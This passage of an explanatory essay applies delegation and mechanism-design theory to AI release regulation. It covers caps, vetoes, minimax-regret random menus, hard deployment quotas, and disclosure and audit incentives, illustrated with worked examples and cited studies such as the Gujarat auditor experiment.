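A veto also can't replace a cap at the top of the scale. The regulator would like to refuse any request above 0.9, but a developer that asks for 0.95 has a model that is safe up to 0.85. Refusing that request would give the regulator a loss of 0.72, compared with 0.01 for approving it, so the developer has little reason to take a threat to refuse seriously. Refusal would make sense only if the regulator took a high request as a sign of a very dangerous model.

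Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply the same model to doctors who earn more by treating more. Patients can refuse treatment but can't prescribe their own. The doctor's bias harms them through excessive treatment and through diagnoses that the doctor distorts to prevent a refusal, and the distortion can do more harm than the excessive treatment. A licensing authority faces a similar risk, since applicants have a reason to tailor what they tell it to its threshold for refusal.

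Licensing looks better if most models are very dangerous. In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, Marino (2007) found that a veto beats delegation if it leads the agent to drop low-quality projects and such projects are likely enough, however far apart the two sides' preferences are. Lubensky and Schmidbauer attribute his disagreement with Dessein to different assumptions about the odds. In the release example, the veto beats a free hand if the highest level at which a model is safe is more than twice as likely to be below 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.2, with all levels within each range equally likely. A regulator that holds this view of new models has a reason to license them, while one that thinks most models are fairly safe would do better with a cap.

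### Why the default decides the matter

Dessein concluded that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Mylovanov (2008), in *Veto-based delegation*, concluded that a veto can achieve the principal's best possible outcome if the principal chooses the default, which Dessein took as given.

In the running example with a bias of 0.1, the right default is 0.9, the same level as the best cap. The developer asks for θ + 0.1 whenever that is below 0.9. From a request for 0.6, the regulator can infer that the model is safe up to 0.5, and it would prefer to order 0.5. But its only alternative to 0.6 is 0.9, which is much worse, so it approves. It refuses any request above 0.9, and the developer gets 0.9. The releases and the loss of 0.0087 are the same as under the cap. The regulator doesn't have to promise not to overrule the developer's requests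 below 0.9, because refusing them would leave it worse off.

This no longer holds if the default moves. An earlier version of the paper, *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004), explains that with a lower default, the regulator is tempted to refuse requests just above it, and with a higher one, the developer can obtain more than the cap would have allowed. With a default of 0.5, for example, the loss in Lubensky and Schmidbauer's most informative outcome is 0.0113, larger than under a free hand. In Mylovanov's restatement of Dessein's finding, a free hand beats a veto whenever the bias is no more than a third of the distance between the default and 1. For a bias of 0.1, this condition holds for a default of 0.7 but not for one of 0.9.

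Some vetoes have a default above zero. Mylovanov cites a US appropriation act for 2006 that provided $340 million for a visitor-tracking system but withheld $160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan. If the committees had refused the plan, the agency would still have had $180 million. An AI regulator could similarly give every developer standing permission to release up to some level and require approval only above it.

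A safety regulator should be wary of adopting the theory's best default as is. Under that default, refusing an application leads to a fairly permissive release, which is harmless in the theory only because developers with dangerous models never provoke a refusal. If a developer misjudged its application, or the regulator misjudged the developer's bias, a refusal could release a dangerous model on overly permissive terms. A default of no release is safer when such mistakes happen, but the regulator learns less of what the developer knows.

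A veto works differently when the developer wants full release whatever its tests show. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), Hu and Lei find that a veto can be the best arrangement in this case if the principal is more averse to risk than the agent. To learn anything from such a developer, the regulator must make it indifferent between asking for more and asking for less, for instance by refusing larger requests more often. This arrangement is fragile because an indifferent developer has no strong reason to be truthful.

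### A regulator that cannot leave the decision alone

Bounded discretion depends on the regulator committing not to overrule a permitted choice. If the regulator can order any release it likes after hearing from the developer, the permitted range has no effect, and their exchange is just cheap talk.

Licensing authorities come close to this when they can attach any conditions to an approval. This power lets them correct a request instead of refusing it, but developers will inflate their requests if they expect the correction. Mylovanov shows that even a modest power to amend can do harm. Suppose the default is 0.9 and the regulator may also substitute 0.5. It will then cut requests between 0.5 and 0.6 down to 0.5, and developers will stop making them honestly. In his model, both sides end up worse off than if the regulator could only approve the request or impose the default.

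Regulators may find it easier to rule options out than to promise to follow the firm's advice. A law might recognise only two kinds of licence and leave the official free to grant either. *Optimal limited authority for principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) analyses this kind of partial commitment, using the example of a university that must either give a lecturer tenure or let them go at the end of a trial period. Giving up the options in between makes the department's recommendation more informative, even though the university hasn't promised to follow it.

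In the release example with a bias of 0.2, the regulator's best plan of this kind is to keep only two options, 0.29 and 0.71. The developer recommends 0.71 whenever its model is safe beyond 0.3. The regulator then expects θ to be 0.65 on average and would prefer to order 0.65, but it follows the recommendation because 0.71 is the closest option left. After a recommendation of 0.29, it would prefer 0.15 but follows the advice for the same reason. Its loss is 0.039, far lower than if it had kept every option open. Kolotilin and colleagues find that this arrangement is better for the regulator than letting the developer choose freely for any bias above about 0.197.

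The table gives the regulator's average loss for two levels of bias.

| Arrangement | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then order any release | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Veto, refusal means no release | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Rule out options, then ask | 0.011 | 0.039 |
| Free hand | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Best cap, or a veto with the best default | 0.009 | 0.029 |

Another way to gain credibility is to share control. *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) considers two decisions that reinforce each other, such as a company's spending on computer systems and the variety of products it offers. Headquarters can get better information from the division manager about one decision by letting the manager make the other. But if the decisions are substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less valuable, sharing control makes the manager's advice worse.

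A fixed rule doesn't depend on any of these devices. Every developer makes the same release, so the regulator learns nothing that would tempt it to intervene, and it would order 0.5 anyway. The case for a fixed rule is therefore stronger when the regulator cannot bind itself. If the regulator can commit fully, or can at least rule options out, some discretion is worth having for any bias below 0.5. If it can only ask, a fixed rule does just as well once the bias reaches 0.25.

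Lobbying pushes the regulator the other way, toward granting exceptions. With a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, the cap binds in 40% of states, and the developer would like an exception in all of them. If the regulator gives in half the time, its average loss rises from 0.029 to 0.035. If it always gives in, the cap no longer constrains the developer. The developer may also spend time and money on persuasion that would be better spent on testing. Economists call such efforts influence activities, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied how restricting a decision-maker's options affects them.

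An exception to this cap makes sense only if the developer can support its request with evidence that someone else can check. The developers that reach the cap have models safe up to some level between 0.6 and 1, so 0.8 is already right on average. All of them would make the same request, and Crawford and Sobel's arithmetic implies that, without such evidence, none could credibly distinguish itself from the others. The range of possible states is 0.4 wide, so a bias of 0.1 would be enough to make their statements uninformative, and their bias is 0.2. The same holds at the best cap for any other bias.

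## When errors are unequal and the odds are unknown

In the release example so far, errors in either direction have mostly been equally bad and every value of the safe level θ equally likely. Neither assumption suits a regulator that fears a catastrophe from a new technology, because an over-permissive release may do irreparable damage and few people would claim to know how often new AI models are dangerous. If over-permissive errors are worse, the case for a rigid rule is stronger. The effect of unknown odds depends on what the regulator doesn't know.

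### When permissive errors cost more

The calculation that follows is a simple extension of the running example, offered as an illustration rather than a published result. Suppose an over-permissive release costs the regulator k times as much as an over-cautious one that misses by the same distance:

- regulator's loss = k(a − θ)² if the release a is above θ
- regulator's loss = (a − θ)² if a is below θ

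A release that is too permissive is as bad as one that is too cautious by s times as much, where s is the square root of k. If k is 9, s is 3, and a release 0.1 too permissive is as bad as one 0.3 too cautious. If k is 100, s is 10, and a release 0.1 too permissive is as bad as withholding a completely safe model.

Under a fixed rule that orders a release of c, the average loss is:

- [kc³ + (1 − c)³]/3

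Raising c by a tiny amount increases the loss from dangerous models by kc² times that amount and reduces the loss from safe ones by (1 − c)² times that amount. These effects balance when sc = 1 − c, where s is the square root of k, so the best fixed rule is c = 1/(1 + s), and its average loss is k/[3(1 + s)²]. A developer with full discretion is too permissive by b in every state, which gives the regulator a loss of kb². The fixed rule is therefore better than full discretion once b exceeds 1/[√3(1 + s)].

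With a cap at c, the average loss is:

- kb²(c − b) + [kb³ + (1 − c)³]/3

Lowering the cap c slightly avoids losses of kb² and adds losses of (1 − c)², each multiplied by the size of the change. These are equal at the best cap, c = 1 − sb. A cap leaves the developer some choice only if it is above b, the lowest release the developer would ever want. The best cap equals b when b reaches 1/(1 + s), and it is then the same as the best fixed rule.

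| Weight k | Best fixed rule | Bias above which a free hand loses to the rule | Best cap for a bias of 0.05 | Bias at which discretion ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.052 | 0.5 | 0.091 |

If releasing too much is as bad as releasing too little, a developer with a bias of 0.2 faces a cap of 0.8. If releasing too much is weighted 9 times as heavily, the cap falls to 0.4, and the regulator's average loss is 0.168, not far below the 0.188 it would lose by fixing the release at 0.25. With a weight of 100, the regulator should allow no discretion and fix the release at 0.091.

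Giving one kind of error more weight has exactly the same effect as increasing the developer's bias. The best cap binds in a share (1 + s)b of states, and this quantity also determines everything else that matters to the comparison between the cap and the fixed rule, including the fraction of the rule's loss that the cap saves. A weight of 9 is equivalent to doubling the bias, and a weight of 100 to multiplying it by 5.5. Forbidding a range in the middle still doesn't help, because the developers that move up across the gap make the error that now has more weight.

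The lower cap still does not restrain developers of the most dangerous models. With a bias of 0.2 and a weight of 9, the regulator gets its extra protection by restricting models of middling safety, but the cap also holds completely safe models to 0.4.

As k grows without limit, the best fixed rule approaches no release at all, but only because the regulator thinks θ could be as low as 0. If outside tests showed that every model was safe up to at least 0.3, the rule would approach 0.3 instead. A regulator that fears catastrophe should therefore care more about evidence on the worst plausible model than on the typical one. As when the two errors are equally bad, a narrower range also leaves less room for discretion. If θ lies in a range of width 0.2 and k is 9, a bias of 0.05 is enough to end discretion.

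The regulator cannot derive k from the arithmetic. The squared loss also rises smoothly, whereas a real catastrophe might happen suddenly once a release passes some critical point.

### Planning for the worst state

All these results average the loss over the possible states, which requires knowing the odds of each state. A regulator that doesn't know the odds can compare rules by regret, which is the loss it suffers minus the loss it would have suffered had it known the state. In the release example, a fully informed regulator would lose nothing, so regret equals loss. Under the minimax-regret criterion, the regulator finds each rule's largest expected regret in any state and chooses the rule for which this is smallest.

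He and colleagues apply this criterion to the release problem, treating both kinds of error as equally bad. If the regulator does not randomise, it should let the developer decide freely when b is at most 1/2 and impose a fixed rule of 0.5 when b is larger.

If the menu contains the release the developer would most prefer in some state, the developer will pick it in that state, and the regret there is b². Restricting the menu elsewhere does not change this. A fixed rule of 0.5 avoids the developer's bias but leaves a regret of 1/4 if the model turns out to be completely unsafe or completely safe. The regulator therefore compares b² with 1/4, and no menu between full discretion and the fixed rule does better.

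A cap at 1 − b has the same worst-case regret as a free hand, b², since a completely safe model then falls short by exactly b. It is also the best cap when all states are equally likely. A regulator that is unsure of the odds can therefore keep that cap without weakening its worst-case guarantee, and will do better than with a free hand if the states are in fact equally likely. Similarly, when one kind of error is worse than the other, a cap of 1 − sb does as well in the worst case as a free hand, and the regulator should switch to a fixed rule at a bias of 1/(1 + s), just as it would if it knew that all states were equally likely.

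### Hedging with a random menu

The regulator can improve on this guarantee by leaving part of the decision to chance. He and colleagues give an example with a bias of 1/2, where letting the developer choose freely and imposing a fixed rule both have a worst-case regret of 1/4. Suppose instead that the regulator permits only a release of 1/4 with probability 1/3, and anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The developer sees which rule was drawn and then chooses.

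| Safe level θ | Regret if only 1/4 is allowed | Regret if 1/2 to 1 is allowed | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The strict menu does badly when the model is very safe and the lenient one does badly when it is not, so mixing them reduces the largest expected regret to 3/16.

Under the best random rule, the developer may always choose a low default release. The regulator always forbids a range just above the default. Above that gap, it usually allows a range of releases, whose floor and ceiling it draws at random. With a bias of 1/2, the default is about 0.41, the gap extends to about 0.59, and the worst-case regret falls to 0.166.

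The gap between the default and the floor keeps the developer with the most dangerous model at the default. That developer would like a release of 0.5, so it would leave a default of 0.41 for any option between 0.41 and 0.59. The higher the random floor, the safer a model must be before its developer crosses the gap. Because the floor varies, the average release rises gradually with safety, even though under any single draw a developer that leaves the default has to jump to the floor or above.

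*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), since merged into the work of He and colleagues, compares the spread of possible releases to money burning because it hurts both the regulator and the developer. The regulator accepts some of this harm because the spread lets the average release respond to the developer's knowledge without giving the developer everything it wants. The regulator treats all very safe models alike because further responsiveness would do too much harm.

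Randomising helps most when the bias is near 1/2, where it cuts the worst-case regret by a third. With a bias of 0.3, the formula from He and colleagues gives a regret of 0.081 instead of 0.09. With a bias of 0.2, the improvement is less than 2%, so a regulator facing a moderately biased developer would gain almost nothing by randomising.

Under this approach, the regulator need not know the developer's bias, only the largest value it could take. He and colleagues show that the rule designed for that largest value still gives the best guarantee, even if the bias varies with the state in some unknown way. If the regulator knows how the bias varies, it can do better. Suppose the developer wants 0.1 more than the regulator when its model is completely unsafe, perhaps because it would share in the damage, and 0.6 more when the model is completely safe. Because the disagreement over dangerous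 models is small, the regulator does best to let their developers choose freely and to draw only a cap at random.

Unknown odds also weaken the argument for bundling decisions, such as letting a developer take more risk with one product if it takes less with another. That argument relies on knowing how the two risks behave. McGovern and colleagues study a regulator that knows neither the odds for each decision nor how the decisions are related. They find that when the two sides' preferences have a similar form for each decision, such a regulator gains nothing from bundling and should apply the best single-decision rule to each.

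### Knowing the average

*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) studies a regulator that knows the average safe level but nothing else about how θ varies. The best rule is again a cap, but the regulator draws it at random, tells the developer what it is, and lets the developer choose any level up to it. With an average of 0.5 and a bias of 0.3, the cap is 1 in 50% of draws, 0.5 in about 9%, and between the two in the rest. If the regulator cannot randomise, its best rule is a fixed cap of 0.75.

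The table compares these results for a developer with a bias of 0.3. The figure for known odds is an average loss, while the others are the worst expected losses the regulator could face.

| What the regulator knows about θ | Best rule without randomising | Best rule with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| All values from 0 to 1 are equally likely | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| The average is 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.073 |
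| Only that θ lies between 0 and 1 | 0.090 | 0.081 |

Randomising over caps does not help a regulator that knows the odds, because a lottery can do no better than the best cap in it. It does help a regulator guarding against the worst case, because any single cap does particularly badly under some pattern of states, and no pattern is as damaging to a lottery. Knowing only the average helps surprisingly little if the regulator cannot randomise, although it removes the need for a default and a gap.

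### Whether a regulator could draw lots

Jia concedes that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but points out that banks have extended credit lines at random in large field experiments. The regulator also doesn't have to randomize each case. Jia notes that lenders could produce the same pattern by setting different repayment terms on otherwise comparable loans, as long as the terms did not depend on how each project turned out. A regulator could likewise set different caps for comparable products and learn from the comparison.

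He and colleagues describe a version that looks more like ordinary licensing. The regulator draws a floor at random and announces it, and the developer either keeps the default or applies for more. The regulator approves an application with a fixed probability. If it approves, the developer chooses within a range; otherwise, the developer gets the default. The announcement matters because a developer that did not know the floor would decide based on the average floor, and its decision would reveal less about its model.

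Even in this form, a safety regulator would find the procedure hard to defend, because two developers with identical models could receive different permissions. A regulator that must give reasons for its decisions could not point to any difference between them. It would also be deliberately refusing sound applications at random, which would be awkward to explain to a court or to the developer's customers.

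Randomising lowers expected regret, but when a decision happens only once, the public lives with the result of a single draw. In the example with a bias of 1/2, a strict draw for a completely safe model produces a regret of 9/16, more than twice the worst outcome under the fixed rule. A lenient draw for a completely unsafe model allows its developer to release it at 1/2. Averages are a reasonable guide for thousands of small decisions, but a much weaker one for a handful of releases, any of which might do irreversible harm.

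The hedge also works only if the developer cannot change what it submits in response to the draw. If a developer could hold back its most dangerous model until the regulator drew a lenient menu, the strict menu would no longer protect anyone. The hedge also adds little when biases are moderate, so most regulators would probably do better with a fixed cap, which gives nearly the same guarantee and is much easier to justify.

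### A hard limit for uncertain technologies

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a firm that gradually and irreversibly scales up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. As it proceeds, the firm may privately learn which kind it has, and it can stop at any time. The regulator has an estimate of how likely harm is, but it doesn't know what the firm will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. The firm is less averse to risk than the regulator, perhaps because it bears only part of any harm.

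The regulator may tax or subsidise the firm at each level of development, and it wants the best guaranteed outcome however the firm might learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that it should leave the firm free up to a hard quota and forbid any development beyond that. Their 2024 version adds a fixed entry fee because the regulator in it also values revenue. In a November 2025 revision, they drop the fee and set the quota where the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself with only its own information.

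For example, suppose scaling a technology to a level l between 0 and 1 brings a benefit of l if the technology is safe and does harm of 9l² if it is dangerous, and the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance of danger. The regulator's expected payoff is 0.9l − 0.9l², which is highest at 0.5, so it sets the limit there. Without the limit, a firm that bears only half of the harm would scale to 1.

Now suppose the firm's tests raise its estimate of the danger to 20%, and the firm stops at 0.44. With the same information, the regulator would have preferred 0.22, but it is still better off than if the firm had continued to 0.5. In the model, whenever the firm chooses to stop before the limit, a more cautious regulator with the same knowledge would want it to stop too. The regulator should therefore not tax or reward the firm below the limit, because either could interfere with that decision.

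Good news is harder for the regulator to use. If the firm's estimate of the danger falls to 5%, both the firm and the regulator want full deployment. If it falls only to 8%, the firm still does, but the regulator wants to limit deployment to 0.64. A firm with either estimate would report 5%, so the regulator cannot tell the cases apart and limits deployment to 0.5 in both.

### How a little learning can mislead

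Koh and Sanguanmoo call the troublesome case weak optimism, in which the firm becomes confident enough to continue but not confident enough to satisfy the regulator. It arises naturally when the harm would be a rare disaster. Suppose again that the chance of danger is 10%, and that a dangerous technology has a one-in-five chance of revealing itself at each stage of development. After three stages without bad news, the estimated danger falls to about 5%, so the firm has learnt something, though it has mostly just waited.

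This challenges the common argument that gradual release makes AI safe because developers learn from experience, which Koh and Sanguanmoo illustrate with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In their model, a firm that learns a little can do more damage than one that learns nothing, because the lack of disasters encourages it to go further. If the potential harm grows much faster than the potential benefit as the technology scales up, only a hard quota limits the regulator's worst-case loss.

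A small difference in attitudes can cause this. In one example, the regulator has a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, on a standard scale where higher numbers mean greater caution. If the firm's coefficient is 1.6, the worst-case loss levels off as the technology grows, but if it is 1.4, the loss grows without limit. The example allows a tax proportional to the scale of development. Such a tax may correct the firm's incentives at its current level of confidence but fail once the firm becomes more confident.

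These are worst-case results, so they do not show that a quota beats a tax on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that if the regulator knew exactly how the firm learnt, the best policy could be a carefully shaped tax. But the right shape would depend heavily on the details of that learning, which a regulator of a new technology is unlikely to know. The argument for a quota is strongest when the possible harms are far larger than the possible gains.

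### Moving the limit

The regulator can raise or lower the quota as it learns more about the technology, but it should respond only to its own information and never to the firm's unsupported assurances. Drug trials follow a similar pattern. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a company test a new drug on more people in each phase. The company may stop at any time, and the agency may refuse to let it continue if the results so far are poor.

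Such a limit also avoids much of the commitment problem found in other forms of delegation. If the firm stops early, the regulator infers that it too would have wanted to stop, so it has no reason to change the rules. If the firm reaches the limit and asks to go further, the regulator still can't rule out that the firm is only weakly optimistic, so it has no reason to agree. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when the technology advances in a finite number of steps, this is the only one of the policies with the best guarantee that a regulator would always want to carry through. Lobbying could still move the limit, as it can move a cap.

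A follow-up paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), lets both sides learn from the passage of time as well as from development. Some side effects appear only after people have used a technology for years, however widely they use it. The best policy then limits how far the technology may have advanced by each date, and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. The same kind of policy remains best when delay also gives people time to develop safeguards.

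Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their quota to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under lighter rules, with limits on the number of customers or the length of the trial. Britain's financial regulator proposed the first in 2015, and by 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had some version. But Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little empirical evidence on whether their usual combination of lighter rules and official guidance is good policy. The available studies suggest that sandboxes benefit the firms that take part, but don't show whether anyone else benefits.

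The theory suggests that a sandbox could go wrong if the regulator promotes the firms it has admitted. Promotion in effect subsidises them to continue, which makes them less willing to stop when they discover a problem. The regulator then loses the main advantage of having left the decision to the firm.

### Why the two approaches disagree

He and colleagues arrive at a free hand, a fixed rule or a lottery, while Koh and Sanguanmoo arrive at a firm limit and find that randomising adds nothing. Both seek the best guarantee, but against different worst cases. The regulator in the release example assumes that the developer knows the state exactly, and fears that the state may be the one in which the regulator's rule does worst. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator already has an estimate of the danger and fears that the firm may know little more than it does. Under their quota, the worst case is a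 firm that learns nothing extra and goes to the limit, as the regulator would have done itself, so anything more the firm learns can only help.

The conflict of interest also differs, and this probably matters more in practice. A developer with a constant bias wants to go 0.2 further than the regulator even when it knows exactly how dangerous its model is. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm and the regulator disagree only while they are uncertain. A firm that knew its technology was harmful would stop at once, as the regulator would want. This is largely why it is safe to leave the firm free below the limit. If a developer would continue despite clear evidence of danger, because it would keep the profits while others bore most of the harm, the theory gives less reason to trust it below the limit.

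A hard quota also depends heavily on the regulator's starting estimate of the danger. In the example above, no limit is necessary if the chance of danger is 5%, but the limit is 0.5 at 10% and 0.22 at 20%. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite research in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of experts' and forecasters' estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. A regulator that takes this disagreement seriously is closer to the position He and colleagues describe, in which it has no reliable odds. It could still impose a hard limit, but would have to set it mainly by deciding how much worse a reckless release is than an over-cautious one.

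## Checking what the firm says

Caps, vetoes and quotas all work around the regulator's ignorance of θ. A free and perfect check would remove that ignorance, so no check can be worth more than the loss that remains under the best arrangement without one. In the running example, with both kinds of error equally bad, that is the loss under the best cap, or under the fixed rule once the bias reaches 1/2.

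Few checks are perfect. For example, an outside test might show only whether the model is safe beyond 0.5. The regulator would then set the best cap for whichever half of the scale remains.

| Bias b | Loss without a check (the value of a perfect one) | Loss after the coarse test | Share of the loss the test removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.021 | 61% |
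| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 75% |

The coarse test adds little when the developer is only mildly biased, because the developer's own choices already use most of what it knows. With a bias of 0.5, a regulator without the test would issue the same order for every model, so learning a single verifiable fact removes three quarters of its loss. Spending on verification therefore helps most where the developer's interests are furthest from the public's.

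Checks are worth more to a regulator in a weaker position. With a bias of 0.1, a perfect check is worth 0.009 to a regulator that can commit to a cap and 0.031 to one that can only ask. With a bias of 0.2, the value of a perfect check rises from 0.029 to 0.168 if over-permissive errors count nine times as much as over-cautious ones.

Whether the developer would welcome a perfect check also depends on its bias. Under the check, it would always get θ when it wanted θ + b, so it would lose b² each time. Under the best cap, its average loss is (8/3)b³, which is less than b² when b is below 3/8. A mildly biased developer therefore prefers the cap. A strongly biased one is better off with the check, because it would otherwise face a nearly rigid rule. So a company that invites inspectors in hasn't shown that its interests are close to the regulator's.

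### Why silence should count as bad news

The regulator may not need to compel disclosure. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, because buyers assume the worst about sellers who don't.

Suppose a developer with a bias of 0.2 can either prove θ or say nothing, and the regulator begins by ordering 0.5 after silence. Developers whose models are safe beyond 0.5 do better by proving it. So do those whose models are safe only up to a level below 0.1, because 0.5 is much more than even they want. The developers who stay silent then have models safe up to between 0.1 and 0.5, so the regulator should order 0.3 after silence. Once it does, developers between 0.3 and 0.5 prove θ, those below 0.1 stay silent, and the average among the silent drops to 0.15. This continues until the regulator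 allows no release after silence. By then, every developer whose model is safe to release at any level above zero has proved θ, so the regulator has learned it without a cap or an audit.

This result requires evidence that nobody can forge and that costs nothing to show. It also requires a regulator that is willing to treat silence harshly and knows the developer has the evidence. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in a 1985 paper on company managers who may or may not have received information that investors would want. Because investors can't tell whether a manager has received any, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

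In the release example, suppose 90% of developers have run the decisive test, and the other 10% have not but cannot prove it. The regulator must treat all silent developers alike, and its best order for them is 0.24. Every developer whose result is below 0.24 stays silent, so even a model that the test showed was unsafe to release at all is released at 0.24. If only half of developers have run the test, the best order for silent developers rises to 0.42, and almost every result below that level stays hidden.

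A regulator can fix much of this without seeing any results. If it requires developers to run the test, or to register each test before running it, a developer's silence about the result again suggests that the result was bad. Registration has to come before the test, because a developer that can decide afterwards whether a test "counted" can still pass as one that never tested.

Developers may also have good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But if a regulator accepts these reasons, a developer can also use them to hide bad news. One way around this is to let an outsider read the evidence and publish a conclusion, provided that someone has also checked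 the outsider's incentives.

### Paying to check

Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on costly state verification is about a borrower who alone knows how well a project has done, and a lender who can find out only by paying for an inspection. If inspections can't be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only when the borrower says it can't pay. The lender doesn't need to inspect a borrower who pays in full, because the sum is the same however well the project did, and the borrower would gain nothing by lying.

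A developer gains by overstating how safe its model is, so the regulator should focus its checks on high claims. This illustrative calculation applies Townsend's logic to the release example. Suppose a check reveals θ exactly and costs m, in the same units as the regulator's loss. If m is less than b², the regulator does best to let every developer release at √m without proof, and to check any developer that claims its model is safe beyond 2√m. If the claim is true, the developer may release at θ. If it is false, the developer may release only at √m.

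When the bias is 0.2 and a check costs 0.01, releases up to 0.1 need no proof, and the regulator checks claims above 0.2, which come from four developers in five. The regulator's average loss, including the cost of checking, is 0.009, compared with 0.029 under the best cap. The best cap would give the same loss if the bias were 0.1, so checking at this cost has the same effect as halving the bias. If a check costs more than the square of the bias, here 0.04, the regulator should rely on the cap instead.

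Townsend noted that random checks could be cheaper still. They work if the chance of catching a false report, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the firm would gain from it. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by overstating a model's safety, and would keep the money even if caught. If the regulator audits one report in ten, the penalty must be above $500 million. If auditors notice only half of the false reports they examine, it must be above $1 billion. A regulator can audit less often if it raises the penalty, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and the law usually sets a maximum fine. Large penalties also make developers more afraid of honest mistakes, which gives them a reason to report in vague terms.

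Some regulators cannot fine at all and can only refuse a release. The threat of refusal deters lying least when the model is most dangerous. Suppose a developer has a bias of 0.2 and a model that is safe up to 0.5, and the regulator orders whatever level the developer reports. An honest report gives the developer a loss of 0.04. A report of 0.7 gives it no loss if nobody checks and a loss of 0.49 if the regulator finds out and blocks the model, so an 8% chance of detection is enough to deter the lie. If the model is safe only up to 0.1, the chance has to be 44%. If no release is safe, only certain detection would deter the lie, because an honest report would also lead to no release and the developer risks nothing by lying. Deterring that developer requires a penalty beyond blocking the model, such as a fine or a suspension of products already on sale.

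### Who pays the auditor

All this assumes that the auditor is careful and reports accurately. In many industries, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat that tested the effects of changing this arrangement.

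Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants could shop around for an auditor, and an audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, so some auditors had presumably not taken them. The regulator believed the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a cursory look.

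The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the study, 233 of them entered the new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
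- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always unannounced.
- From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones.

Duflo and colleagues found that 29% of audits under the old system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would not attract attention. The new system made such reports 80% less likely. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at plants that still hired them directly, so the improvement came from the terms of the work, not from better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the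 limit.

This is unusually good evidence, because the experiment measured the reform's effects on both the auditors' reports and the pollution itself. But the researchers introduced all four parts of the reform together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the effects. The researchers did find other evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. The evidence may also apply less well to AI models, because a second team could measure the pollution again two weeks later, whereas a model's capacity for harm is harder to measure and two competent evaluators might disagree about it in good faith.

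Theory helps to explain why a flat fee would probably not have been enough. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu, 2026) models an intermediary, such as an AI auditor, who privately decides how thoroughly to investigate and bears the cost. The principal can tie payment only to the action that follows, such as approval or refusal. A flat fee is enough if the auditor already values the outcome as the principal does, but an auditor with no stake in the outcome would take the fee and test nothing. Tying payment to the action helps, but no payment can induce some kinds of investigation, because the few possible actions reveal too little about how the auditor worked. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which payment can also depend on the true state, which makes efficient investigation possible. Gujarat's repeat visits supplied an estimate of the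 true state. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a second evaluator that reruns a random sample of the first one's tests.

### Auditing an algorithm

An auditor with good incentives may still be unable to understand the system it audits. One response is to permit only systems simple enough to understand. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out when that is wasteful. In their delegation model, a lender builds a credit-scoring algorithm and a regulator sees only a short description of it, such as a simple regression that approximates the algorithm using a few variables. The regulator can dictate everything the description covers, and the lender chooses the rest.

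If the regulator bans anything more complex than the description, it controls the algorithm completely but gives up accuracy. Blattner and colleagues show that such a ban can be best only if the regulator's ideal algorithm is easier to summarise than the disagreement between the two sides. In practice, a ban would usually be best only if the disagreement were very large or the loss of accuracy small. The choice between a fixed rule and discretion in the release example depends on the same trade-off. Here, though, Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator has the same data as the lender, so it lacks understanding rather than facts.

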